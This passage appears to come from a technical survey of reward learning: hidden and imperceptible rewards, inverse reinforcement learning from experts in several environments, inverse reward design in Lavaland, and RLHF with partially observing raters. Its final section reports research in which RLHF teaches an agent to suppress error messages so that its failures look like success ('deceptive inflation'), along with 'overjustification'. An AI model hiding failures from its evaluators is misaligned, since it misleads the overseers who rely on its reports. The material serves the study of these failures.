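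With a single network, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind about 4.0 times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half (3.3), although the figure varied widely between runs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated this kind as a "super-plant" because its code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. Under both cautious policies, the robot watered this kind about a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants more often.

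The cautious method is a better compromise than assuming the worst everywhere, but it relies on the networks disagreeing. In this test, their training examples showed that some plants should not be watered. The researchers didn't report how the method did on the harder problem, where every cactus was out of sight. If all 500 networks had learned that anything resembling a plant should be watered, even the most pessimistic estimate would have favored watering the cacti.

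### Rewards the agent has to measure for itself

In a monitored MDP, someone or something computes the reward, but the agent may not see it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers rewards that the agent is never shown, because they depend on facts about the world that it doesn't directly perceive. For example, a person in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa cares about saving a life there but will probably never see the person who was saved.

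Such a reward can be impossible to pursue even when the agent knows the reward function. In Kosoy's example, an agent has two buttons and observes the same thing whichever it presses. In one candidate environment, the left button leads to a state worth 1 and the right button to a state worth 0, and in the other the buttons are reversed. The agent starts in a state worth 0.5 and can press either button at every step, so there are no traps. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew its environment would collect 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9.5. An agent that gives the two environments equal odds expects 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, and no policy can raise that expectation.

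We could try to avoid the problem by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen, but this hides the regret, even though it leaves every policy's expected total unchanged. The expected value is 0.5 at every step, so even the informed agent seems to collect only 5, and the loss of 4.5 no longer appears.

Kosoy solves this by restricting which rewards count as meaningful. The reward must depend only on what Kosoy calls the instrumental state, which specifies how likely each observation would be under every possible future course of action. If two hidden states would produce the same observations whatever the agent did, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward in the two-button example breaks this rule. The reward must also change continuously with the instrumental state and respect mixtures. For example, a state that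 behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others must have the average of their rewards.

Kosoy proves that these conditions hold exactly when the agent could measure the reward by an experiment. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to end and a rule that scores what the agent saw. The average score must equal the reward of the state where the experiment began, though individual scores may differ from it.

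For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see every ball and every bin, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell how well it is doing. If it weighs a few balls, it can work out its reward by looking. In a harder example, an agent makes paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows what the agent has made but also sets the machinery moving, which ruins the paperclips. The agent has to experiment with the levers, look occasionally, and then keep the shutter closed, so most of its paperclips exist where it can't see them.

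To prove that an agent can learn to act well for such a reward, Kosoy assumes a good deal:

- The designer supplies the reward function and an experiment that measures it.
- The experiment takes a limited time on average, whatever the environment.
- The agent sees which of finitely many states it is in, though it doesn't know what the states mean until it has learned the dynamics.
- There are no traps.

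Under these and some technical conditions, the agent's regret per step, averaged over its prior, falls to zero as γ approaches 1, roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1 − γ. If we treat n = 1 ÷ (1 − γ) as the number of steps that matter, total regret grows roughly as n^(2/3), the same rate as for Krueger and colleagues' agents, which give up some reward for each reading. Kosoy's agent also gives up reward to learn, because it interrupts its work to run experiments.

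The most demanding assumption is that the designer can supply the experiment. The theorem guarantees that such an experiment exists for any meaningful reward, but the owner who couldn't define a clean flat would now have to specify a procedure whose average score equals the flat's cleanliness. If the procedure counts only visible dust, the agent will learn to sweep dust under the rug.

Kosoy also notes that the definition excludes a preference people may want a robot to have, about what happens after it is destroyed. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet, which would destroy it but save the person behind it. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, it can't distinguish between the worlds that could follow. Those worlds are then one instrumental state with one reward, so the robot can't prefer the world where the person lives. Destruction is also a trap, so the guarantee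 doesn't cover it.

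## An expert observed in more than one environment

A robot that never sees a reward can still use inverse reinforcement learning to infer one from an expert's demonstrations. The expert here never takes over the controls. In a single environment, very different rewards usually explain the same behaviour. The robot can rule out many of them by watching the expert pursue the same reward in another environment, where the actions have different effects.

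### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose an expert uses two buttons to steer a robot between a kitchen and a study. In the first flat, button A takes the robot to the kitchen and button B takes it to the study, whichever room it is in. The discount rate is 0.9.

If the expert always presses A, the learner can tell only that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the study. This follows from a condition that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It applies to an expert who never makes a mistake and a reward R that depends only on the state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, the expert's policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

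(T(π) − T(a)) × (I − γT(π))⁻¹ × R ≥ 0

Each row of the matrix T(a) corresponds to a state and gives the probability of each next state after action a. T(π) gives these probabilities for the actions the expert takes, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γT(π))⁻¹ × R lists the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expert's action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. In the first flat, this reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(study). A constant reward always satisfies the condition because it makes every action equally good.

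An expert who sometimes varies is more informative. Many models assume an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Such an expert tries every action now and then but prefers the better ones:

ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = (long-run value of A − long-run value of B) ÷ λ

If the expert presses A 90% of the time, the left-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. With λ = 1 and a reward that depends only on the room, a step in the kitchen must be worth about 2.4 (2.2 ÷ 0.9) more than a step in the study. So the learner finds out how much the expert prefers the kitchen.

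The ambiguity returns if the reward can also depend on which button the expert presses. Cao and colleagues prove that we can then choose any value function v we like, and exactly one reward function will both have that value function and explain the expert's policy:

reward for action a in state s = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Suppose the expert in the first flat presses each button half the time, and λ is 1. The table shows the rewards that two choices of v produce.

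| Room and button | Leads to | Reward if v is 0 everywhere | Reward if v is 10 in the kitchen, 0 in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, A | kitchen | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Kitchen, B | study | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Study, A | kitchen | −0.69 | −9.69 |
| Study, B | study | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When v is 0, the expert doesn't care what happens. With the other v, the expert gains a lot by leaving the kitchen and loses a lot by going back. Under both rewards, the expert presses the buttons at random in this flat.

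The two columns differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward that cancels out along any path. Entering the kitchen subtracts 9, and leaving one step later adds 10, which the discount reduces to 9. A robot that stays longer receives 1 per step, which is just enough to offset the delay. A robot that starts in the kitchen receives the 10 without first losing the 9, but its overall gain is the same whatever it does next, so the shaping doesn't change how its plans compare.

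Cao and colleagues also explain the ambiguity by counting. With 100 states and four actions, the reward function has 400 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only three independent probabilities per state, or 300 numbers, so 100 remain free, one for each state. Watching the expert for longer improves the estimates of those 300 numbers but doesn't add any more.

### Experiments that remove the ambiguity

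Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which a better experiment would remove. Representational ambiguity covers harmless changes to the reward, namely adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. Experimental ambiguity exists because the expert never faced a choice that would have revealed the difference between the candidate reward functions.

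In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It might also value another cell, y, that lies on the way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it does value y. In a further maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so the experimenter learns something about how the two rewards compare.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics needs surprisingly few environments to learn the expert's reward function. Their method assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert never makes a mistake.

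The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. To do this, the experimenter pairs up the states and gives the expert two actions in each state, one that stays there and one that moves to the other state in the pair. The expert's choice shows which of the two is better. Each experiment compares all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so the experimenter needs six experiments to find the best of 64 states and six more to find the worst.

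The experimenter then offers the expert a choice in every remaining room. The expert can stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best room or the worst one. If the best room is worth 1 and the worst 0, and the expert would accept a 31% chance of the best room but refuse a 29% chance, the present room is worth about 0.3. The experimenter adjusts the odds in each room after each choice, so every experiment halves the range of possible values for all the rooms at once. Seven experiments determine every value to within 0.01.

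That makes 19 environments for 64 rooms and only 27 for 1,024 rooms. In general, the number of environments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

A real experimenter can build walls in a maze but can't set every transition probability precisely, such as making a door lead to the best room with probability exactly 0.31. For a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. At each step, the learner keeps the set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour so far. It then picks the environment where observing the expert would reduce the volume of this set the most in the worst case.

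The greedy method is not much worse than the best possible strategy. It needs at most 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35 environments, to remove as much volume as the best strategy can guarantee with five, less at most a thousandth of the total volume. Computing each choice exactly is too hard, so in practice the learner has to approximate it by sampling.

Amin and Singh also measured how inaccurate the inferred rewards can be when the expert is observed in only one environment. In a grid of 100 cells, one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had a reward of 0. Even with the best single maze they tried and the best settings for a standard method, the largest error in the inferred rewards was above 5.

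### When two environments settle the reward

The expert's natural variation can make even a second environment enough. Each environment gives its own version of the formula of Cao and colleagues, and both versions must produce the same reward. For every state and action, therefore,

λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × (average v₁ next) = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × (average v₂ next)

The learner knows the policies and the dynamics but not the values v₁ and v₂, which together are 2|S| numbers for |S| states. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, but their definition of "sufficiently different" is hard to check.

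Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action a, they write down the block of rows

[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions into one matrix. Its rank is the number of equations that are independent of one another. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. The rank can't be any higher, because adding a constant to the reward never changes what the expert does.

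Now suppose the learner sees the expert in a second flat, where button A keeps the robot in its present room and button B moves it to the other one. Each reward still belongs to the same combination of room and button. The stacked matrix is:

| Room and button | v₁ kitchen | v₁ study | v₂ kitchen | v₂ study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Study, A | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
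| Kitchen, B | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Study, B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

For instance, in the row for the study and button A, the robot starts in the study in both flats. In the first flat it moves to the kitchen, which gives 1 for the study and −0.9 for the kitchen. In the second flat it stays in the study, which gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The rank is 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the reward is identifiable. We can check this with an expert who presses the buttons at random in both flats. The logarithms are then all equal and cancel, and the rows give these equations:

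- Kitchen, A: 0.1 × v₁(kitchen) = 0.1 × v₂(kitchen), so the kitchen has the same value in both flats.
- Kitchen, B: v₁(kitchen) − 0.9 × v₁(study) = v₂(kitchen) − 0.9 × v₂(study), so the study also has the same value in both.
- Study, A: v₁(study) − 0.9 × v₁(kitchen) = 0.1 × v₂(study), so the study is worth the same as the kitchen.

The last row adds nothing new. Its four values are equal, so the reward is the same for every room and button, and the learner can conclude that the expert has no preference among them. An expert who cared about the deposit on the kitchen would behave differently in the second flat, pressing B about 99% of the time in the kitchen and almost always in the study.

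If the learner watches the expert twice in the first flat, the last two columns repeat the first two and the rank is only 2. The deposit on the kitchen then remains possible, no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

Rolland and colleagues found that pairs of environments often pass the test. They generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A pair of 100-cell grids also passed, though they differed only in how often the expert slipped to a random neighbouring cell, which was 20% of moves in one and 40% in the other. Two environments with the same dynamics can pass if the expert's discount rate differs between them, because that changes how the expert weighs a reward now against a reward later. The first flat passes this version of the test too.

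### Getting by with one environment

Extra knowledge about the reward can replace the second environment. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the room, it can reject the reward with the deposit on the kitchen, because that reward assigns 0.31 to one button and 9.31 to the other in the same room. In the first flat, this knowledge is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

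Economists often assume instead that the learner knows the reward for one action in every state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls this the anchor-action assumption and traces it to a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives one equation per state for the unknown values, and these equations always have exactly one solution. If the assumed rewards are wrong, everything the learner infers from them is wrong too. Suppose pressing A is known to be worth 0 in both rooms and the expert presses the buttons at random. The values are then 6.9 in both rooms, so pressing B must also be worth 0.

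A known deadline can also help the learner identify the reward. The expert plans ten steps ahead, then nine, then eight, and its behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify a reward that stays the same over time, if the learner knows what the final state is worth and the expert's actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states.

### What the expert cannot affect

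Observing the expert in more environments doesn't always help identify the reward. Suppose some flats are warm and others cold, and the temperature changes over time but the expert can't influence it. If we add 5 to every reward on warm days, every policy in a given flat collects the same extra amount, so the expert behaves exactly as before, even if the weather follows different rules in each flat. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward can't be identified from any number of experts when there is such an exogenous variable, which the expert's actions never affect.

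The missing information does no harm as long as nobody can change the temperature. But if a robot uses the reward in a new flat where it can reach the thermostat, it will need to know how much the owner values warmth, and it can't learn that from the demonstrations.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether a reward will work in a particular new environment. Any reward that fits the observed behaviour will work there if seeing the expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind that the expert couldn't control, they never identified the full reward. But after observing experts under four wind patterns, they inferred rewards that produced optimal behaviour under other wind patterns too.

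They also tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, identification required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix had rank 552. The inferred reward still predicted the firm's behaviour correctly when productivity was much more volatile. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could identify the weights exactly.

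### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations are often expensive. A robotics laboratory can change an object's friction or weight cheaply, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses, from a fixed set of dynamics, where to ask for the next demonstration. Amin and Singh's greedy method also chooses from a fixed set, but its guarantee is stated in terms of the number of environments and doesn't account for the noise in an entropy-regularised expert's choices.

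The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the learner requests demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, because it doesn't yet know enough to judge which are informative.
2. In the active phase, it estimates how much each option would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and chooses the option that would reveal the most. It then updates its estimate of the reward and chooses again.

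An environment is informative if a small change in the uncertain part of the reward would noticeably change what the expert does there. Another demonstration in the first flat would reveal nothing about the deposit on the kitchen, because the expert's behaviour there doesn't depend on it, but a demonstration in the second flat would be informative.

Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's worst loss across the available dynamics. The loss is the value given up by following a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward instead of the true one. After the warm-up, the bound falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. For dynamics outside the set, the bound includes an extra loss for any part of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce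 this extra loss.

The result builds on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), which proves a rate of 1/n for a single fixed environment, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees were of order 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement could take a hundred times as many demonstrations.

In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. With active selection, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy it got from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. This result came from a version that skips the warm-up and isn't covered by the proof. The two-phase algorithm caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations. The warm-up that the theory requires depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers used a third of the demonstrations for it.

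The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wanders at random there, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

The benefit depends on how much the available dynamics differ. The choice among them made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward. In a setting where some were much more informative than others, the researchers took the rewards inferred from 100 demonstrations and tested them on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The worst loss was 0.126 for active selection without a warm-up, 0.136 for active selection with a warm-up, 0.196 for taking the dynamics in turn and 0.244 for using one set throughout.

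Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner can compute the best policy for each set of dynamics, and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known λ. If the expert falls short of this ideal, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to the shortfall. All the experiments used small environments and simulated experts that met the assumptions exactly.

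### When the learner has to estimate the dynamics

The learner may have to estimate the dynamics by watching the expert. An entropy-regularised expert eventually tries every action, so if it can also reach every state, the learner can count how often each action leads to each next state. But even small errors in these estimates can change the rank of the matrix. If the learner watches the expert twice in the first flat and estimates slightly different dynamics each time, the matrix may have a rank of 3, even though the second visit added no information about the reward.

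Rolland and colleagues provide a safer test based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds to changes in different directions. A singular value of zero means that the learner can change the unknown values in some direction without violating any of the equations. The smallest one here is always zero because of the constant. The true environments pass the rank test if the second smallest, σ, satisfies

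σ > ε × √(2 × number of actions) × the larger discount rate

where ε is the largest error in any of the estimated transition matrices. For the two flats, σ is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 1.8ε. The test therefore works if ε is below about 0.11, and it is enough for every transition probability to be within five percentage points of the truth.

If the second flat is instead a copy of the first, except that each button sends the robot to the wrong room 1% of the time, the rank is still 3 and the reward is still identifiable by the theorem, but σ is only about 0.013. An error in the expert's estimated log-probabilities can then become more than 70 times larger in the inferred values, compared with at most five times for the original pair. The error in the estimated dynamics falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. Skalse and Abate's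 finding that a mild mistake about the dynamics can badly distort the inferred reward is therefore most worrying when the environments are nearly alike.

### Goals or errors

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. An owner who never cleans behind the sofa may not mind the dust there, or may always forget about it. If the owner also forgets in every other flat, observing them in more flats won't help the learner tell which explanation is right.

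*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function.

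Three of the explanations they construct are absurd but fit every possible person perfectly:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

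A learner that knows nothing about the planner is in the same position as an agent whose reward readings may be corrupted in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann use the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever the learner does, its regret may be at least half of the worst possible regret.

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when too many fit, doesn't work here. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the absurd ones contain little else. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is more complex. Reversing both the goals and the planner also gives an account about as simple as the original. For example, if the expert presses A 90% of the time, either the kitchen is worth 2.4 more than the study and the expert usually chooses well, or it is worth 2.4 less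 and the expert usually chooses badly.

The learner therefore needs assumptions about the planner that it can't infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. A designer could try to build the shared assumptions into the learner.

If the expert has the same λ in both flats but the learner guesses its value wrongly, the inferred reward is multiplied by a positive number, which doesn't change which choices are best. If the learner assumes λ is the same in both flats but the expert is more careful in one, the learner may infer the wrong preferences. It can sometimes detect this mistake. The two-flat example has four equations, only three of which are independent, so the fourth serves as a check. If the expert's behaviour violates it, no reward explains the behaviour in both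 flats, and one of the assumptions must be false. The check can't detect an expert who reliably chooses badly in both flats, because the reversed reward fits that behaviour perfectly.

Even the random part of the expert's behaviour has more than one explanation. In dynamic discrete choice, a family of models from economics, people always choose what they like best, but their preferences vary from moment to moment for reasons hidden from the observer. Kang proves that, for a suitable distribution of these hidden reasons, this model predicts exactly the same behaviour as an entropy-regularised expert. An observer therefore can't tell from the data whether the expert pressed B by mistake, for variety or because the expert liked B best at that moment.

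Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful when the expert is competent and the task is familiar. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that existing methods can work well on well-specified problems, but they argue that such methods can't establish a person's reward without further assumptions, however powerful they become.

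### What the expert believes

A competent expert may also be misinformed. The formula of Cao and colleagues uses the dynamics to infer what the expert was hoping for, so it must use the dynamics the expert believes in. In their survey, Rawat and Rust describe the economist's task as inferring from behaviour how patient people are, what they want, and what they believe about the consequences of their actions.

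Beliefs and preferences can substitute for each other. Suppose again that the reward depends only on the room, λ is 1 and the expert in the first flat presses A 90% of the time. The size of the preference depends on what the expert believes about the buttons:

| What the expert believes | Extra value of a step in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Each button always works | 2.4 |
| Each button works three times in four | 4.9 |
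| The buttons are the wrong way round | −2.4 |

The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so an expert who doubts the buttons must want the kitchen more to press A that often. Seeing the expert in a second flat helps only if the learner knows what the expert believes there. Otherwise, each new flat adds more unknown beliefs. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is more plausible for someone who has lived in a flat for years than for someone who has just moved in, but the learner most needs to see the expert in a new flat. The learner must also see the expert's actions correctly, unlike the robot that misread its owner in rooms A and B.

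### Acting on a set of possible rewards

When the evidence leaves several rewards possible, the learner can select one that is robust to this ambiguity instead of picking arbitrarily. Villin and colleagues cite two papers on this approach, from 2025 and 2026, by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli. They also cite 2026 work by Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues on transferring a reward from one environment to a particular new one. The guarantees in that work hold only if the demonstrations cover the situations the expert would meet in the new environment.

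A robot can make a robust choice by minimising its worst-case regret. Suppose an expert who never makes mistakes always went to the kitchen, so a step there gives at least as much reward as a step in the study. The designer assumes that the difference is at most 10. The robot is now in a flat where getting to the kitchen reduces its reward by 4, and it will have time for only one step there. If it goes, it may lose 4, because the rooms may be equally good. If it stays in the study, it may miss out on 10 − 4 = 6, so it goes to the kitchen. If the designer had set the limit at 7, the robot would stay in the study, because it could miss out on only 3.

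## Stated goals and ratings from people who saw only part of the situation

People can also tell an agent what they want by writing a reward function or rating its work. Both depend on what the person knows. A designer writes a reward function with certain environments in mind, and a person rating an episode may have seen only part of it.

### A written reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to drive to a target quickly but keep off the grass. The engineer writes a reward function with a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for driving on grass. Later the robot comes across lava. The reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it will drive through the lava if that is the shortest route.

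Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat the written reward as an observation about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, where the true reward determines what counts as good:

probability of writing a function, given the true reward ∝ exp(β × the true reward the robot earns in training when it follows that function)

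The number β measures how good the designer is at this. At β = 0, the designer picks a function at random. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior of a true reward ∝ its prior × exp(β × the reward earned in training) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponentials over every function the designer could have written. Without Z, a candidate that assigned a high reward to everything would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

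For example, suppose a patch of grass lies between the robot and its target in training, and the detour over dirt lowers the true reward by 1. The robot assigns probability 0.5 to crossing the grass lowering the true reward by 3, and 0.5 to it having no effect. For lava, it assigns probability 0.1 to a reduction of 10 and 0.9 to no effect. The designer can choose from four reward functions, which penalise grass, lava, both or neither. The robot takes the detour if the function penalises grass and crosses the grass otherwise.

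The designer penalises grass and omits lava. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is

- e⁻¹ ÷ (2e⁻¹ + 2e⁻³) = 0.44 if crossing the grass costs 3
- e⁻¹ ÷ (2e⁻¹ + 2e⁰) = 0.13 if it costs nothing

The robot's belief that the grass matters therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.77. The penalty for lava appears in neither line because no training route crosses lava, so the probability that the penalty is 10 stays at 0.1.

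In larger problems, Z is hard to compute because the robot has to work out its best behaviour for every function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z in two ways. One uses a random sample of these functions. The other finds the behaviour that the written function produces in training, treats it as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

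### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often a robot entered a lava cell during a test run.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise all four kinds of cell, including lava and the target. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may have learned to rely on the wrong sensor. A robot that infers the true reward takes into account that the designer had no reason to prefer either sensor based on the training maps, so it heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

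Two harder versions gave the robot 50 numerical readings per cell and no indicator for lava. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward directly to readings from 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognise the three terrains and assigned rewards based on its predictions.

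The robots that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously avoided lava reliably in the simple versions, and did much better than robots that took the stated reward literally when the reward was fitted to the readings. The classifier made the task harder for every method because it has to label lava as one of the terrains it was trained on. If it labels even one lava cell as the target, a literal robot may go straight to that cell.

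These results show that the robots avoided lava, but not how much reward they gave up to do so, since a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

### When caution helps and when it stalls

A robot that knows its reward is uncertain can still take risks. In the example above, the expected loss from lava is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it if doing so saves 3. The Lavaland robots drew a sample of rewards from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst case. Such a robot goes around the lava, because the possible loss of 10 is greater than the saving of 3.

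Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for a whole route, probably because a single sampled reward then didn't have to contain the worst value for every terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for the candidate rewards. Suppose one candidate gives 10 for turning left and 0 for turning right, while another gives 5 for left and 6 for right. The worst cases are 5 for left and 0 for right, so the robot turns left. If we add 20 to both numbers in the first candidate, its preference for left is as strong as before, but the worst cases become 5 for left and 6 for right, so the robot turns right.

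One remedy is to set the reward at the starting position to zero in every candidate reward function. The robot then stalls if every route to the target crosses unfamiliar terrain, just as a robot that assumes the worst about hidden rewards won't cross an unmonitored tile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by setting the average reward of the training behaviour to zero, so that the robot looked for routes like those it took in training. They suspect this worked because the test maps usually contained such routes.

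As with hidden rewards, caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

A designer can choose a milder form of caution by having the agent lower its estimates when they are uncertain. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned from demonstrations in a grid where it was unsure of one tile's reward. It valued the route through the tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2 when it used the average of its posterior. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the average, the value of the route through the tile fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

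Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will matter more than planning cautiously. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that an agent that never asks before acting keeps making mistakes at a constant rate in ambiguous situations. If the agent instead asks k questions, each with m equally informative answers, its error rate in those situations falls roughly in proportion to 1/mᵏ, so three yes-or-no questions would cut it to about an eighth.

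The robot can infer the wrong reward if it misjudges which environments the designer had in mind. If it believes the designer tested it on maps where the shortest route crossed lava, it will take the lack of a lava penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and that designers make no systematic errors.

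### Ratings of a partial record

A rater may not see everything that happened in the episode they are rating. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs or episodes, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to maximise the predicted reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the agent sees everything but its raters do not.

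An evaluator sees a record o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o), the probability that the full episode was s. Each episode has a return G(s), its total true reward. The evaluator's estimate for the record is

estimated return = the sum, over all episodes, of B(s|o) × G(s)

The model assumes that evaluators usually prefer the record with the higher estimate:

probability of preferring o to o′ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (estimate for o − estimate for o′)))

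If β = 1 and evaluators prefer one record to another 73% of the time, they estimate its return to be higher by 1. With enough comparisons, a learner can recover all the estimates up to a harmless constant. If the evaluators saw the whole episode, these estimates are the true returns. Standard RLHF also treats them as the true returns when the evaluators saw only part of the episode.

### Hiding failures and proving innocence

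In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the graphics chip. It can stop, try with error messages on, or try with them suppressed. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5.

The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the agent either stopped (a return of 1) or hid a failure (a return of −5). An evaluator who considers these equally likely estimates the return at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is better than the −4 for a visible failure, so hiding errors makes the agent look better.

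The table compares true and estimated returns for two combinations of the chance of success and the evaluator's suspicion, which is the probability that a log without CUDA hides a failure.

| Agent's choice | True return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Estimated | True return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
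| Try, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try with error messages on, but RLHF trains it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. On average, the evaluator overestimates the return of the agent's policy by more than that of the best policy, so the agent's policy looks better. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

In the second case, the agent should stop, but the evaluator would then probably suspect a hidden failure. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower true reward so that the evaluator underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what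 to do next.

They prove that these two failures cover every case in which a policy looks best but isn't, provided that each state always produces the same observation. The reason is simple:

estimated return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

If a policy has a higher estimated return than the best policy but a lower true return, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

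Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always help. When the chance of success is 50%, suspicion above 83% stops the agent from hiding errors. When it is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right choice. Trying while hiding errors always looks better to evaluators than stopping, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

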